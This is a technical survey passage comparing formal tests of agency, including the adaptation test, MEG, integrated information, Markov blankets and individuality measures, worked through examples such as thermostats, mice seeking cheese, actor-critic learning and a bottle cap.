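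One common measure of such an animal's behaviour is the mutual information between its sensors and its later motor outputs. Two animals with the same input-output behaviour always have the same value, whatever their wiring. Albantakis notes that the value can fall as animals get better at tasks that require memory, because their actions then depend more on what they remember and less on what they currently sense.

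Integrated information, written Φ, comes from a theory of consciousness and is meant to capture how a system is wired. It measures how far the system's causal influence on itself exceeds what its parts would have if the connections between them were cut. Researchers calculate it by putting the system into each of its possible states instead of waiting for those states to occur. Suppose two binary units copy each other at every step. If both are set at random, their current values determine their next values, so the pair carries 2 bits of information about its own future. Cutting either connection destroys some of this information. Now suppose that the first unit copies a sensor and the second copies the first. The pair carries 1 bit about its own future, but the second unit has no effect on the first, so the two don't form an integrated whole and Φ is zero, as it is for every network without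 loops.

Two simulated animals could therefore navigate equally well while only one had any integrated information. This result makes sense if an agent has to be a unified thing that determines its own states, but integrated information is a poor basis for predicting what a system can do. Albantakis points out that artificial networks without loops have reached superhuman performance at tasks that supposedly require creativity. Baltieri adds that, under the theory, agency exists only at the scale where Φ is highest. That would make it hard to count both a company and its employees as agents.

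### Memory and adaptation as a necessary condition

Kagan and colleagues also look inside the system. With x for the input and r for the output, their three classes are:

- Class I: r = αx + noise. The system scales its input and has no memory. The factor α may change over time, but not in response to the input.
- Class II: r = T(x) + noise. The rule T can change the input in kind and can use memory, but the rule itself stays the same.
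- Class III: r = Tₜ(x) + noise, where the next rule, Tₜ₊₁, depends on the present rule and the present output.

Only systems in Class III meet the necessary condition for agency.

Kagan and colleagues simulated one electronic device for each class. The first was a "thermostatic switch" that alternated between two values of α. The second was a memristor, a component whose resistance depends on the voltage or current it has received. The third was a memristor with added mechanisms that slowly adjusted the strength and baseline of its input according to its recent activity.

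When the input was a steady wave, the switch responded instantly. The plain memristor's output depended on whether the input was rising or falling, which indicates memory, but it traced the same loop in every cycle. The adaptive memristor's loop gradually shifted. Its response also increasingly lagged behind a square wave, whereas the plain memristor's lag stayed constant. These results show that the three devices differ as intended, but Kagan and colleagues do not try to quantify adaptivity precisely.

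Another of Kagan and colleagues' tests is less convincing. They swept the input's frequency from 0.1 to 10 cycles a second and fitted a straight line to the input and output in each four-second window. The slope, or gain, rose for the adaptive memristor and settled to a constant for the plain one. But a simple electronic filter that passes slow signals and blocks fast ones would also show a changing gain. With a cut-off of one cycle a second, its gain would fall from about 0.99 to 0.01. The filter's rule never changes, and they place such filters in Class II. A changing gain can therefore indicate either memory or adaptation, as they acknowledge.

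The simulated switch also differs from an ordinary thermostat because an external clock changes its α regardless of the input. Kagan and colleagues list on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. A thermostat fails the condition in either class. Real thermostats often need memory. If one switches the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, its output at 20 degrees depends on which limit it reached last.

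The boundary between Class II and Class III matters more and is less clear. Kagan and colleagues put the plain memristor in Class II because its resistance changes according to a fixed law. But the adaptive memristor's adjustments also follow fixed equations. It belongs in Class II if its adjustable strength and baseline count as part of its state, since its rule then never changes, and in Class III if they count as part of the rule. Kagan and colleagues reject the view of Abel and colleagues that agency depends on a frame of reference, because it would make agency a property of the observer's perspective. Yet under their own condition, the device's class depends on which of its variables an observer treats as its state.

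## How the choice of variables changes the verdict

The results of the adaptation test and MEG, like the class of the adaptive memristor, can change when only the description of a system changes. Kenton and colleagues work through an example in an appendix to their paper.

### Four models of one thermometer

A designer draws a blueprint, and a workshop uses it to build a thermometer, which may or may not give correct readings. The designer would draw a different blueprint on learning that the workshop now interpreted blueprints differently or that customers used another temperature scale. When the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the readings are correct, the adaptation test labels the blueprint a decision and correct readings the goal, with the thermometer only a means to that goal.

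Another modeller may leave out the blueprint because they don't care about it. The workshop would make a different thermometer if the scale changed, so the thermometer now counts as the decision. A third modeller may leave out the readings, in which case the thermometer counts as the goal. The last row of the table is not in the appendix, but it follows from the same reasoning.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Goal |
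|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |
| Thermometer, reading | Thermometer | Correct reading |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |
| Blueprint, reading | Blueprint | Correct reading |

The first two rows differ on whether a change of scale affects the thermometer's mechanism variable because, as Kenton and colleagues explain, the two models use that name for different things. In the first model, it is the workshop's way of turning blueprints into thermometers, which stays the same when the scale changes. In the second, it is how often each kind of thermometer gets made, which does change because it includes the effect of the designer's choices.

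The labels also shift predictably. If the model leaves out a goal, the goal's direct causes get the label instead, and if it leaves out a decision, the decision's direct effects do. The speed of a passenger walking through a train also depends on whether it is measured from the train or the platform, but anyone who knows the train's speed can convert between the two. Converting between thermometer models requires knowing which variable is missing, which someone investigating an unfamiliar system doesn't know. The third modeller would conclude that the designer simply wants thermometers of a certain kind, and would be surprised when a new temperature scale led to a new blueprint.

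### The mouse with and without mechanism variables

Something counts as making a decision in every thermometer model, but in only one of the two diagrams that MacDermott and colleagues draw of the mouse that always walks to the cheese. The plain diagram has arrows from the cheese's position to the mouse's move, and from both of these to whether the mouse gets the cheese. The other adds mechanism variables. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the adaptation test finds an agent only in the second diagram, even though they consider the two essentially the same causal model. The mouse's MEG is 0.69 in both.

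The conflict is slightly smaller than this suggests. Kenton and colleagues require every ordinary variable to have exactly one mechanism variable, and their discovery procedure returns an error if a diagram breaks this rule. The plain diagram breaks it, so strictly speaking the test gives no verdict on that diagram. But the user still has to decide which facts about the world belong in mechanism variables.

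Kenton and colleagues' distinction between lasting changes and changes to a single trial offers some guidance, but it makes the verdict depend on what counts as a trial. Suppose a mouse runs through a maze every hour, and someone moves the cheese every Monday. If each run is a trial, the cheese's position is a lasting condition, and a mouse that learns the new position each week is adapting its policy. If each week is a trial, the position is an ordinary variable, and the mouse is following one fixed rule, which is to search on Monday and then keep returning to the same place. To find adaptation with weekly trials, an experimenter would have to make a change that lasted many weeks, such as moving the cheese every night. A mouse that learned each new position but never changed how it searched could therefore count as an agent with hourly trials but not with weekly ones.

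### How MEG depends on the target and the options

MEG does not use mechanism variables, but its user must choose which variables the system's goal may be about. The table gives the three toy thermostats' scores, in nats, for the best goal of each kind.

| What the goal may mention | Perfect | Sticky | Jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort at noon | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 |
| The heater alone | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
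| The heater and the morning temperature | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0.69 |

If goals are defined only over the heater's state, only the jammed thermostat seems to have a goal. "Keep the heater on" predicts its behavior perfectly, but the perfect thermostat looks random because "on when it is cold" also depends on the temperature. If goals are defined over both the heater's state and the morning temperature, the jammed thermostat scores the same as the perfect one, as would every deterministic policy. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this result by letting the user exclude the system's own actions from the variables used to define goals. They mention penalizing complicated utility functions as an alternative.

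They also note that the score may depend on how finely the user divides a variable's values. For example, suppose a mouse faces eight doors, with cheese always behind door 3. It goes through door 3 half the time and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random. If the model records which door it chooses, its MEG for getting cheese is

ln 8 − (½ ln 2 + ½ ln 14) = 0.41.

If the model records only "door 3" or "another door", the mouse picks each option half the time and scores zero. The mouse still finds the cheese four times as often as a mouse choosing doors at random, but the score doesn't reflect this because the model gives the other seven doors combined the same weight as door 3.

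The values that the target can take also matter. Suppose there is cheddar on one side and brie on the other, and the mouse always goes to the cheddar. The score is zero if the target's values are only "cheese" and "no cheese", because the mouse gets cheese whichever side it chooses, but 0.69 if the target distinguishes the two cheeses.

Dividing the target more finely can never lower the MEG score, because any goal that treats the newly separated outcomes alike is still available. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell a goal from a more specific version of it, such as winning a tennis match from winning it within a certain time. If a player always wins quickly, the best goal that may mention time scores at least as high as the best goal that may not, so MEG can't show that the player doesn't care about the time.

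### The argument that agency is frame-dependent

Abel and colleagues generalise from cases like these. Their argument has three steps:

1. A system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its outputs in pursuit of that goal. They take these properties largely from the enactivist definition of agency.
2. Whether a system has each property depends on a prior commitment. They call the four commitments together a reference frame.
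3. Agency is the combination of the properties, so it depends on a reference frame as well.

They support the second step one property at a time. For the boundary, they cite physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, in which the stick can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings. Similarly, a learning algorithm's boundary could include the whole neural network that processes its observations or just the last few layers. The optimal policy can depend on where the boundary lies.

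For the source of action, Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks down, and rely on Kenton and colleagues' remark that discovering an agent is relative to a choice of variables. For goals, they use a broken thermostat much like the jammed one. For adaptation, they consider a policy that maps each input to an output. The policy is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the mapping itself has to change.

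The second step is convincing for many systems, but the third doesn't follow from it. Whether an oak is to the left of an elm depends on where one stands, and so does whether the elm is to the left of the oak, but both are never true from the same place. Similarly, a rock might have each of the four properties in some frame but never all four in the same frame, in which case it would not be an agent in any frame. To show that a particular system's agency is frame-dependent, Abel and colleagues need one reasonable frame in which it is an agent and another in which it isn't. The thermometer example doesn't provide these, because all four models contain a decision, but the example of the mouse whose cheese moves on Mondays comes closer.

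Even where agency depends on a frame, the choice of frame need not be arbitrary. *Local Compositional Complexity* (2025) discusses a similar problem with entropy in physics. The entropy of a gas depends on which state variables, such as temperature and pressure, the experimenter uses to describe it, so some have called entropy "anthropomorphic". But once someone has listed the possible variables, a single criterion can determine which to use for a given state and how precisely to record each one.

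Ohmura and colleagues object that when researchers describe agents from outside, the result may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. Examining the internal mechanism removes that source of variation, but researchers must still choose the variables that describe the mechanism, as with the memristor.

### Variables that someone can measure and set

Kenton and colleagues offer some rules for choosing variables. It should be clear how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism. Each variable's values should cover every possibility and exclude one another. The variables should also be logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another.

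These rules exclude "what the designer really intends" unless someone can say how to measure and change it. They also forbid including both a room's temperature and whether it is above 20 degrees, because nobody can set the first to 15 and the second to "yes". *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) applies the independence requirement to goals. If one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible, their utilities are linked by logic, not by cause and effect. The paper therefore treats a utility as a function of the model's variables instead of as a separate variable.

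All four thermometer models satisfy the rules, however, and so do both descriptions of the eight doors. Kenton and colleagues also advise including the aspects of the environment that either give an agent influence or are valuable in themselves. This advice is sensible for modelling a familiar system, but someone searching for an unknown agent would have to guess which aspects those are before running the test.

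### Descriptions that preserve cause and effect

Research on causal abstraction sets a stricter condition for a simple causal model to faithfully summarise a detailed one. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains, intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying the result should give the same outcome as simplifying first and then making the corresponding intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) reduces a small neural network to the algorithm it carries out by leaving variables out, merging variables and merging values.

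The condition would rule out dividing the eight doors into "doors 1 to 4" and "doors 5 to 8". Sending the mouse through one of the first four doors could mean door 3, which leads to cheese, or door 1, which doesn't, so the effect of the intervention is undefined. But it would allow "door 3" and "another door", because the other seven doors all have the same effect. This means it allows both the description in which the mouse scores 0.41 and the one in which it scores zero. The condition preserves what the doors cause, but MEG also depends on how many doors there are.

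Causal abstraction does not select a level of detail either. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) says that whether a network implements an algorithm is "always relative to a specific alignment" between their variables. *Parasite Features* (2026) describes how some versions of the theory let researchers train a function that re-encodes the network's activity before they compare it with the algorithm. The more flexible this function is, the less a successful match reveals about the network.

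Jørgensen and colleagues extend causal abstraction to models that contain agents, mainly to study when several agents act as one. Since a constant utility would make every variable an agent, they call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. They report a proof that non-trivial agency cannot emerge at higher levels of abstraction, which would limit how far a coarse description could turn a system without agents into an agent. But their definition of "non-trivial" is weak enough to include the corroding valve, because the valve's behaviour changes with the flow and any behaviour is optimal for a constant utility. The adaptation test excludes the valve.

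### Variables that observers find useful

Abel and colleagues suggest choosing frames by how well they predict or explain. This would eliminate contrived variables, such as one that records the temperature on Mondays and the position of the cheese on all other days. It might not settle the case of the thermometer, because the designer needs the blueprint as a variable, while a buyer needs only the thermometer and its readings. If we kept only the variables that most people find useful, the blueprint might be left out, and the thermometer would then count as the decision.

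Prediction alone is also a poor guide to the right level of detail. If we chose whichever target variables gave the highest MEG, we could include the system's own inputs and outputs, and the jammed thermostat would again score as high as the perfect one. The rule therefore has to penalize detail, so that an extra variable or a finer set of values raises the score only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty for specifying it. "Keep the room comfortable" could then score better than a list of what the heater does on each kind of morning, at least for a system with enough different situations to make the list long.

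The size of the penalty and the initial list of candidate variables are also choices. For the entropy of a gas, *Local Compositional Complexity* suggests starting with the quantities that physical laws conserve. Abel and colleagues offer no such list for agents and leave open which principles for selecting a frame are defensible.

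## Where one agent ends and how many there are

After choosing the variables, someone still has to decide which of them belong to the same agent. The test of Orseau and colleagues, MEG and empowerment all leave this to the user, so none of them can be used to detect that the user drew the boundary in the wrong place. For example, if someone treats two mice as one system that chooses a pair of moves, MEG returns one score for the pair.

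Other tests search for the boundary. Blanket detection looks for variables that separate an inside from an outside, and the approach of Krakauer and colleagues compares ways of dividing a set of variables into a system and its environment. The adaptation test of Kenton and colleagues finds decisions and goals and groups them into agents, but it doesn't assign anything else to an agent. It would classify a mouse's whiskers and memory as chance variables, just like the ice.

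### Two agents or one in actor-critic learning

In actor-critic learning, a form of reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with a single choice. The critic produces a list, Q, of its estimates for each possible action. The actor chooses an action, A, and the actor's utility is the critic's estimate for that action, Y = Q(A). The action affects the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the estimate is correct.

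Suppose going left earns 3 and going right earns 5. The critic estimates these rewards correctly, and the actor goes right. An experimenter then swaps the rewards. If the experimenter holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor keeps going right, because its utility depends only on the critic's estimates. If the critic can adapt, its estimates change to match the new rewards and the actor goes left. The adaptation test therefore finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high estimate and the critic's is an accurate one, so neither has the reward itself as its goal.

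A coarser model includes only the action, the state and the reward. In this model, the action responds to changes in the reward, so the test finds one agent, whose goal is the reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

The choice of diagram matters for safety analysis. Kenton and colleagues discuss a third diagram, raised by Christiano in 2019, that looks reasonable but treats only the critic as an agent. Applying standard methods for analysing a single agent's incentives to this diagram wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. The two-agent diagram is correct, but those methods don't apply to it. The coarse model gives the expected answer, so it seems the better choice for predicting what the whole system will do to the world, while the finer one would be more useful for finding out why the system had learned badly.

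### A human and a robot with one goal

In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences, which only the human knows. In the version that Kenton and colleagues consider, the human and the robot each make two decisions, and all four affect the same utility. The adaptation test wrongly attributes all four decisions to a single agent.

The error comes from the rule for grouping decisions. The procedure links each decision to the utility it serves, then assigns everything connected by these links to one agent. Under this rule, someone who makes two moves towards one goal correctly counts as one agent, but a human and a robot with the same goal also count as one, because their pattern of links is the same. The rule can also count one person as two agents, for example if someone chose lunch for its taste and a book for its plot, and the two choices had no utility in common.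 Kenton and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, because no experiment of this kind could show whether one agent or two made the independent decisions.

One suggested way to separate agents that share a utility is a condition called sufficient recall. In a graph of decision rules, an arrow runs from one rule to another whenever the best choice of the second depends on the first. An agent has sufficient recall if the arrows among its own rules never form a loop.

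Suppose a human knows whether she wants tea or coffee and presses one of two buttons. A robot sees only which button she pressed and brings her a drink. The robot's best rule depends on which button she uses for tea, and her best rule depends on what the robot brings when she presses each button. These dependencies form a loop, so the human and the robot would count as separate agents. If one person did both jobs and remembered what she wanted, she could fetch the right drink whatever the buttons meant, and there would be no loop.

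Kenton and colleagues leave this repair to future work. The repair seems to detect differences in information more than differences between agents. If the robot also knew which drink the human wanted, the loop would disappear and the two would again count as one agent. Conversely, a person who left herself a coded note, then forgot both the code and what she had wanted, would count as two agents.

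### Blankets within blankets

Cells make up bodies, ants make up colonies and people make up firms. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes nested Markov blankets, with one around each cell and a larger one around the organism, and suggests that social groups and colonies could have them too.

*Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) explains how several agents can form a larger one under the free energy principle. Each agent's sensory and active states either face outwards, to the world beyond the group, or inwards, to other members. In a football team, a shot at goal faces outwards and a call to a teammate faces inwards. The outward-facing states form the team's blanket. The inward-facing states become part of the team's inside, as does whatever carries signals between the players. The construction has three conditions:

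1. The members influence one another only through their blankets.
2. Each member's own inference runs faster than the influence between members, so that its quick fluctuations average out.
3. The group as a whole has a steady long-run pattern.

The second and third conditions are hard for a firm to meet. Employees may take a week to change their minds while messages arrive every minute, and a growing firm is not in a steady state. The group also needs a blanket of its own, and exact blankets are rare even for single systems.

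Where the conditions hold, the team and each of its players count as agents, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either level. It also doesn't determine which side of a blanket is the agent. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) points out that its equations treat internal and external states symmetrically, so a blanket encodes the policies of both sides. A defender of the approach, commenting on Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D's *Decomposing Agency* (2024), agrees that the two sides are not mathematically distinct and says that people usually pick the smaller one.

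Blankets can also overlap, so counting them is a poor way to count agents. *A Matter of Time* (2026) describes an organism as having many partly overlapping blankets, for example around its metabolism and around its sensing and response, and doesn't claim that every one of them is real.

The adaptation test can count a group as an agent without counting its members as agents. Suppose each ant in a colony follows a fixed rule of taking whichever path smells more strongly of other ants. Ants on the shorter path return sooner and leave more scent, so most ants end up taking it. If someone then makes that path much longer, the traffic may shift to the other one even though no ant's rule has changed. The test could then count the colony as an agent but none of the ants. It could count both a firm and its employees as agents, because employees adapt too.

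### Choosing the best division

*A coarse-graining account of individuality* (2023) explains that n variables can be divided into a system and an environment in 2ⁿ − 2 ways, which is 6 for three variables and 1,022 for ten. The approach of Krakauer and colleagues can rank these divisions. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* adds the rule that a group is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts can and any addition makes the prediction worse.

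Unlike a blanket, this rule gives a reason to prefer one level. Taken strictly, it forbids nesting. A cell and the body containing it can't both qualify, because each would have to predict itself better than the other predicts itself. Both can qualify only if additions are limited to one variable at a time, since adding one more cell might make the prediction worse even if adding all the others would make it better.

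A card game invented for this report shows how much this rule and the adaptation test can differ on the number of agents. Ann, Bob and Cal each show a red or a blue card in every round. Ann earns a point for showing the colour Bob showed in the previous round, while Bob and Cal each earn a point for showing the colour Ann showed in the previous round. Ann and Bob never make mistakes, but Cal shows the wrong colour 10 per cent of the time. Ann and Bob toss coins to choose their first cards.

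The adaptation test yields three agents. If the game started paying Ann for showing the opposite colour, she would switch and the others would keep their rules. The same is true of Bob and Cal.

To apply the individuality rule, take the information that a group's present cards provide about its next cards, and divide it by the entropy of the next cards. The number of bits alone would not work, because adding a player never lowers it. Over many games, the shares after the first round are:

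| Group | Share of the next cards' entropy predicted |
|---|---|
| Ann, Bob or Cal alone | 0 |
| Bob and Cal | 0 |
| Ann and Cal | 0.53 |
| Ann and Bob | 1 |
| All three | 0.81 |

Ann's next card depends on Bob's present one, so her present card doesn't help predict it. Ann's and Bob's present cards together predict their next cards perfectly, but including Cal adds uncertainty because he makes mistakes. Under this rule, Ann and Bob therefore form one individual, and Cal belongs to none.

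The counts differ because the adaptation test groups decisions by the goals they serve, while the individuality test groups variables by how well they predict themselves. If Ann and Bob put their points into a common pot, and the model had one variable for its total, the adaptation test would find two agents. If all three players shared the pot, it would find one. The individuality result would not change in either case, because the players would still show the same cards. If Cal stopped making mistakes, adding him to Ann and Bob would no longer make the prediction worse, and no group would pass the individuality test. The adaptation test would still find three agents under the original scoring.

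There are obviously three people. A defender of the individuality rule could fairly reply that their cards provide very little data about them, and that applying the rule to data on their bodies might give three individuals.

The number of agents in a group of real cells can change over time. *Community First Theory* (2026) applies a measure of informational closure to *Tetrahymena*, a single-celled organism, as it divides into a community of eight cells. Early on, 97 per cent of the cells were strongly coupled to their siblings. In the middle phase, 27 per cent were informationally closed, although their states were still correlated with their siblings'. Some of the coupling returned before the next division.

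### Agents as patterns in space and time

A fixed set of variables is a poor way to pick out something that moves. A glider in the Game of Life, for example, soon leaves the squares it started on. In *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, Biehl, Ikegami and Polani argue that a representation of agents must allow for metabolism, movement and the possibility that an agent could have behaved differently.

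In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) represent an entity as a pattern, meaning particular values of particular variables at particular times. An entity acts at a given moment if another entity could have occupied the same variables in identical surroundings and then continued differently. The surroundings therefore can't be used to predict which continuation will follow. Random events also meet this definition, and Biehl and Polani rely on the choice of entities, or on a later definition of goal-directedness, to exclude them.

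The user has to supply the list of patterns that count as entities, and *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* proposes choosing those in which every part makes every other part more probable. Suppose two coins are tossed and left on a table, and someone records both at three moments. The probability that the first coin shows heads at two given moments is ½, compared with ¼ if the moments were independent, so heads at one moment makes heads at the other more probable. The rule correctly separates the coins, because neither coin's state makes the other's more probable. But it counts each coin four times, for eight entities in total, because any two moments of a coin form an entity and so do all three together.

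### Agents made of parts

Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D say an agent needs goals, the ability to plan, awareness of its situation and the means to carry out its plans. Different systems can supply these. A firm, as a legal entity, has the goal of maximising shareholder value, its board makes the plans and its employees carry them out. The employees are agents themselves as well as part of the firm's means of acting. The firm's boundary is harder to locate when it buys services it needs, and Cotton-Barratt and Raymond D ask whether the boundary should then include the suppliers. The board's resolutions might count as decisions under the adaptation test, but the test wouldn't determine whether the suppliers are part of the firm.

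Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes it favours. To combine several agents, they raise each one's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiply the results and rescale them so they add up to 1.

Lee and colleagues prove that any agent can be split into any number of different weighted parts. For example, suppose a mouse goes left for food half the time and right for water half the time. It could be split into a hungry part that goes left with probability 0.8 and a thirsty part that goes right with probability 0.8, with equal weights. Probabilities of 0.9 would work equally well. The mouse's behaviour therefore doesn't determine what its parts are or how many it has. Lee and colleagues don't claim that such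 parts correspond to identifiable circuits in a neural network.

A stricter condition is that every part should gain from joining the whole. Lee and colleagues define an agent's welfare from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability that the agent gives it. With only two outcomes, as for the mouse, no combination of two different agents can benefit one without harming the other, but with three outcomes both can gain. Suppose one part of a person gives curry a probability of just under 0.6 and pizza 0.4, while another gives curry the same probability and sushi 0.4. Each gives the remaining dish 0.0001. Combined with equal weights, they choose curry 98 per cent of the time, and each part's average welfare rises from −0.67 to −0.60.

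This condition would exclude many arbitrary groupings, but it doesn't single out one level. Lee and colleagues prove that an agent can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. For instance, a person might benefit from joining a productive team even though the part of her that wants to sleep does not.

Another option is to count coherent sets of beliefs and desires. *How to Count AIs* (2026) examines this option for an AI agent that creates seventeen instances of itself to work on one task. It finds that such sets are very hard to identify in a swarm like this, and also considers whether to count by model, by instance or by shared goals.

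*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) measures incoherence in the beliefs of agents built from several language-model components. Each component can be coherent even when the whole is not. Suppose one component gives rain a probability of 0.6 and another gives no rain a probability of 0.6. The nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5, and the distance to it, 0.14, measures the incoherence. This distance cannot establish whether seventeen instances are one agent, because separate agents can agree on every forecast and one person can hold both beliefs about the rain.

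## Thermostats, bottle caps, rivers, evolution and markets under each test

*Comparison of terms related to agency*, a wiki page, lists about twenty examples against which to check definitions of an agent. Thermostats, bottle caps and evolution are on the list, but nobody has filled in the answers. Rivers and markets are useful additions because both seem to head somewhere without anyone steering them. Since a verdict depends on how someone describes the system, each of the five needs a fixed description:

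- The thermostat has a target of 20 degrees. Each morning it reads either 18 or 22, and it switches a heater on at 18 and off at 22. The heater adds 2 degrees by noon.
- The bottle cap is a rigid disc screwed onto a full bottle of water.
- The river's water takes the lower side wherever its course forks.
- Evolution acts on a population of dark and light moths that rest on tree trunks. Birds eat more of the moths that stand out, and young moths inherit their parents' colour.
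- The market consists of many bakers who sell identical loaves and can undercut one another.

In the table, S marks a verdict that the test's authors state, and D marks one derived by applying their test to these descriptions. The table omits the free energy principle because it applies to anything that persists, so it would not distinguish the five systems.

| Test | Thermostat | Bottle cap | River | Moths | Bread market |
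|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: agent or device? | Borderline (S) | 0.5, no evidence either way (D) | Device (D) | Borderline (D) | Borderline (D) |
| Kenton and colleagues: does it adapt to new consequences? | No, but yes with its designers (S) | No, but yes with its designers (D) | No (D) | Yes, over generations (D) | Yes, if bakers pursue profit (D) |
| MacDermott and colleagues: MEG | 0.69 for staying near 20 degrees (D) | 0, since it has one option (D) | 0.69 for reaching lower ground (D) | 0.64 for survival, once the colours have settled (D) | Maximum for total gains (D) |
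| *The ground of optimization*: is it an optimizing system? | Yes, with the room and heater (D) | No (S) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) |
| Kagan and colleagues: does its activity change its rule? | No (S) | No (D) | Yes (D) | Yes (D) | Yes, if bakers learn (D) |
| Barandiaran and colleagues: does it maintain itself by its own norms? | No (D) | No (D) | No (D) | Each moth does, the population doubtfully (D) | Each baker does, the market doubtfully (D) |

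### The thermostat on the knife edge

According to Orseau and colleagues, Dennett describes the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. They place it "on the knife edge" because it is about equally simple to describe it with a rule, to start heating if the temperature is too low, or with a goal, to keep the temperature close to the setting. They don't calculate a probability for it, and the formulas from their gridworld don't put it on the knife edge.

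Suppose the thermostat has faced each reading n times and has always responded correctly. If the device description fits a separate rule to each reading, each contributes a factor of 1/(n + 1), and the device likelihood is 1/(n + 1)². On the agent side, let there be two goals, staying near 20 degrees and getting away from 20 degrees. The record contains 2n correct decisions, so the first goal gives it a probability of 1/(2n + 1). The second gives it the same probability, because the formula averages over all error rates. The result is

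P(agent) = (n + 1)² / [(n + 1)² + 2n + 1].

This is 0.85 after 10 observations of each reading and 0.98 after 100. As with the mouse and the cheese, the thermostat looks more and more like an agent because each response has to be learned separately under the device description.

A different class of devices removes most of this advantage. With two readings and two actions, there are only four deterministic rules: the correct one, its reverse, always on and always off. Suppose each whole rule has a weight of ¼ and a single error rate for both readings. The correct rule and its reverse then predict the record as well as the goals do, while the other two predict it badly. The device likelihood is therefore about half the agent likelihood, and P(agent) stays at about 0.67 however long the record gets. If the agent description also has four goals, one matching each rule, the two descriptions are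 identical and P(agent) is exactly 0.50.

The last column of the next table applies the same formulas to a jammed thermostat that leaves the heater on at every reading.

| Device rules | Goals | Correct, n = 10 | Correct, n = 100 | Jammed, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for each reading | Near 20, away from 20 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.00003 |
| Four whole rules | Near 20, away from 20 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00001 |
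| Four whole rules | Near 20, away from 20, heater on, heater off | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only the bottom row is consistent with the knife-edge remark, but it also gives the jammed thermostat the same score as the working one. The choice between the rows depends on whether "keep the heater on" should count as a goal, which cannot be determined from the record.

The result also depends on the weights. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty on goals. If the thermostat's rule and its goal each take 10 bits to write down, and the rule takes almost no time to compute, the doubled penalty makes the odds 1,024 to 1 in favour of a device.

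### Swapping the heater for a cooler

Kenton and colleagues imagine someone changing the heater so that it cools the room, say by 2 degrees, instead of warming it. The thermostat still switches it on at 18 degrees, which takes the room to 16, and leaves it off at 22, when switching it on would have brought the room to exactly 20. An existing thermostat won't adapt, so it fails the adaptation test. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so the thermostat passes when the system includes them.

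MEG for staying near 20 degrees is 0.69, or ln 2, both before and after the swap. The thermostat used to make the better choice at each reading and now makes the worse one, but the unsigned score is the same for both. The signed version drops to −0.69. These figures assume that utility falls with every degree of distance from 20. If the room instead counts only as comfortable or not, and 22 degrees is comfortable but 18 is not, the score after the swap is zero, because with the cooler in place a cold room stays uncomfortable and a warm one stays comfortable whatever the thermostat does.

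The Bayesian test gives the same result for a record made entirely after the swap as for one made entirely before it, since getting away from 20 degrees is one of the two goals. The result is very different if the record covers both periods. Suppose it contains 10 observations of each reading before the swap and 10 of each after, for a total of 40 decisions. A thermostat that knew about the swap and had either goal would have reversed its behaviour halfway through, so each goal fits only half of the decisions. The separate rules for the two readings fit all of them, and P(agent) falls below one in ten billion. This result matches that of Kenton and colleagues.

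The swap also changes whether the room, heater and thermostat count as an optimizing system under Flint's definition. Before the swap, a cold room returns to 20 degrees, but afterwards a room that starts at 18 degrees gets colder every day.

Kagan and colleagues note that modern thermostats use algorithms to predict the temperature, and that some accounts would count a sufficiently complex thermostat as an agent. They object that a thermostat "merely reacts" and has no internal dynamics for weighing alternatives, and they put even one that adjusts its own threshold in their lowest class. But suppose a thermostat compares the noon temperature with the morning's and reverses its rule whenever the room has moved away from 20 degrees. After a day in which the cooler moved the room away from 20 degrees, it would start cooling warm rooms and leaving cold ones alone. It would pass the adaptation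 test without its designers changing it. It would also seem to meet Kagan and colleagues' condition, because the effects of its output change its rule. A few extra lines of code could therefore reverse both verdicts, so neither test sets a high standard for machines.

### The bottle cap dispute

Some definitions count a system as optimizing a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. In *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, Filan objects that these definitions would count a bottle cap as optimizing for water staying in the bottle.

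A bottle cap can score as high as a person on optimization power. Suppose an open bottle keeps its water through a day in a rucksack only once in 100 times. Relative to that default, a cap that always keeps the water in scores 6.6 bits. Someone who carried the open bottle upright all day without spilling would get the same score, though only the person has to act.

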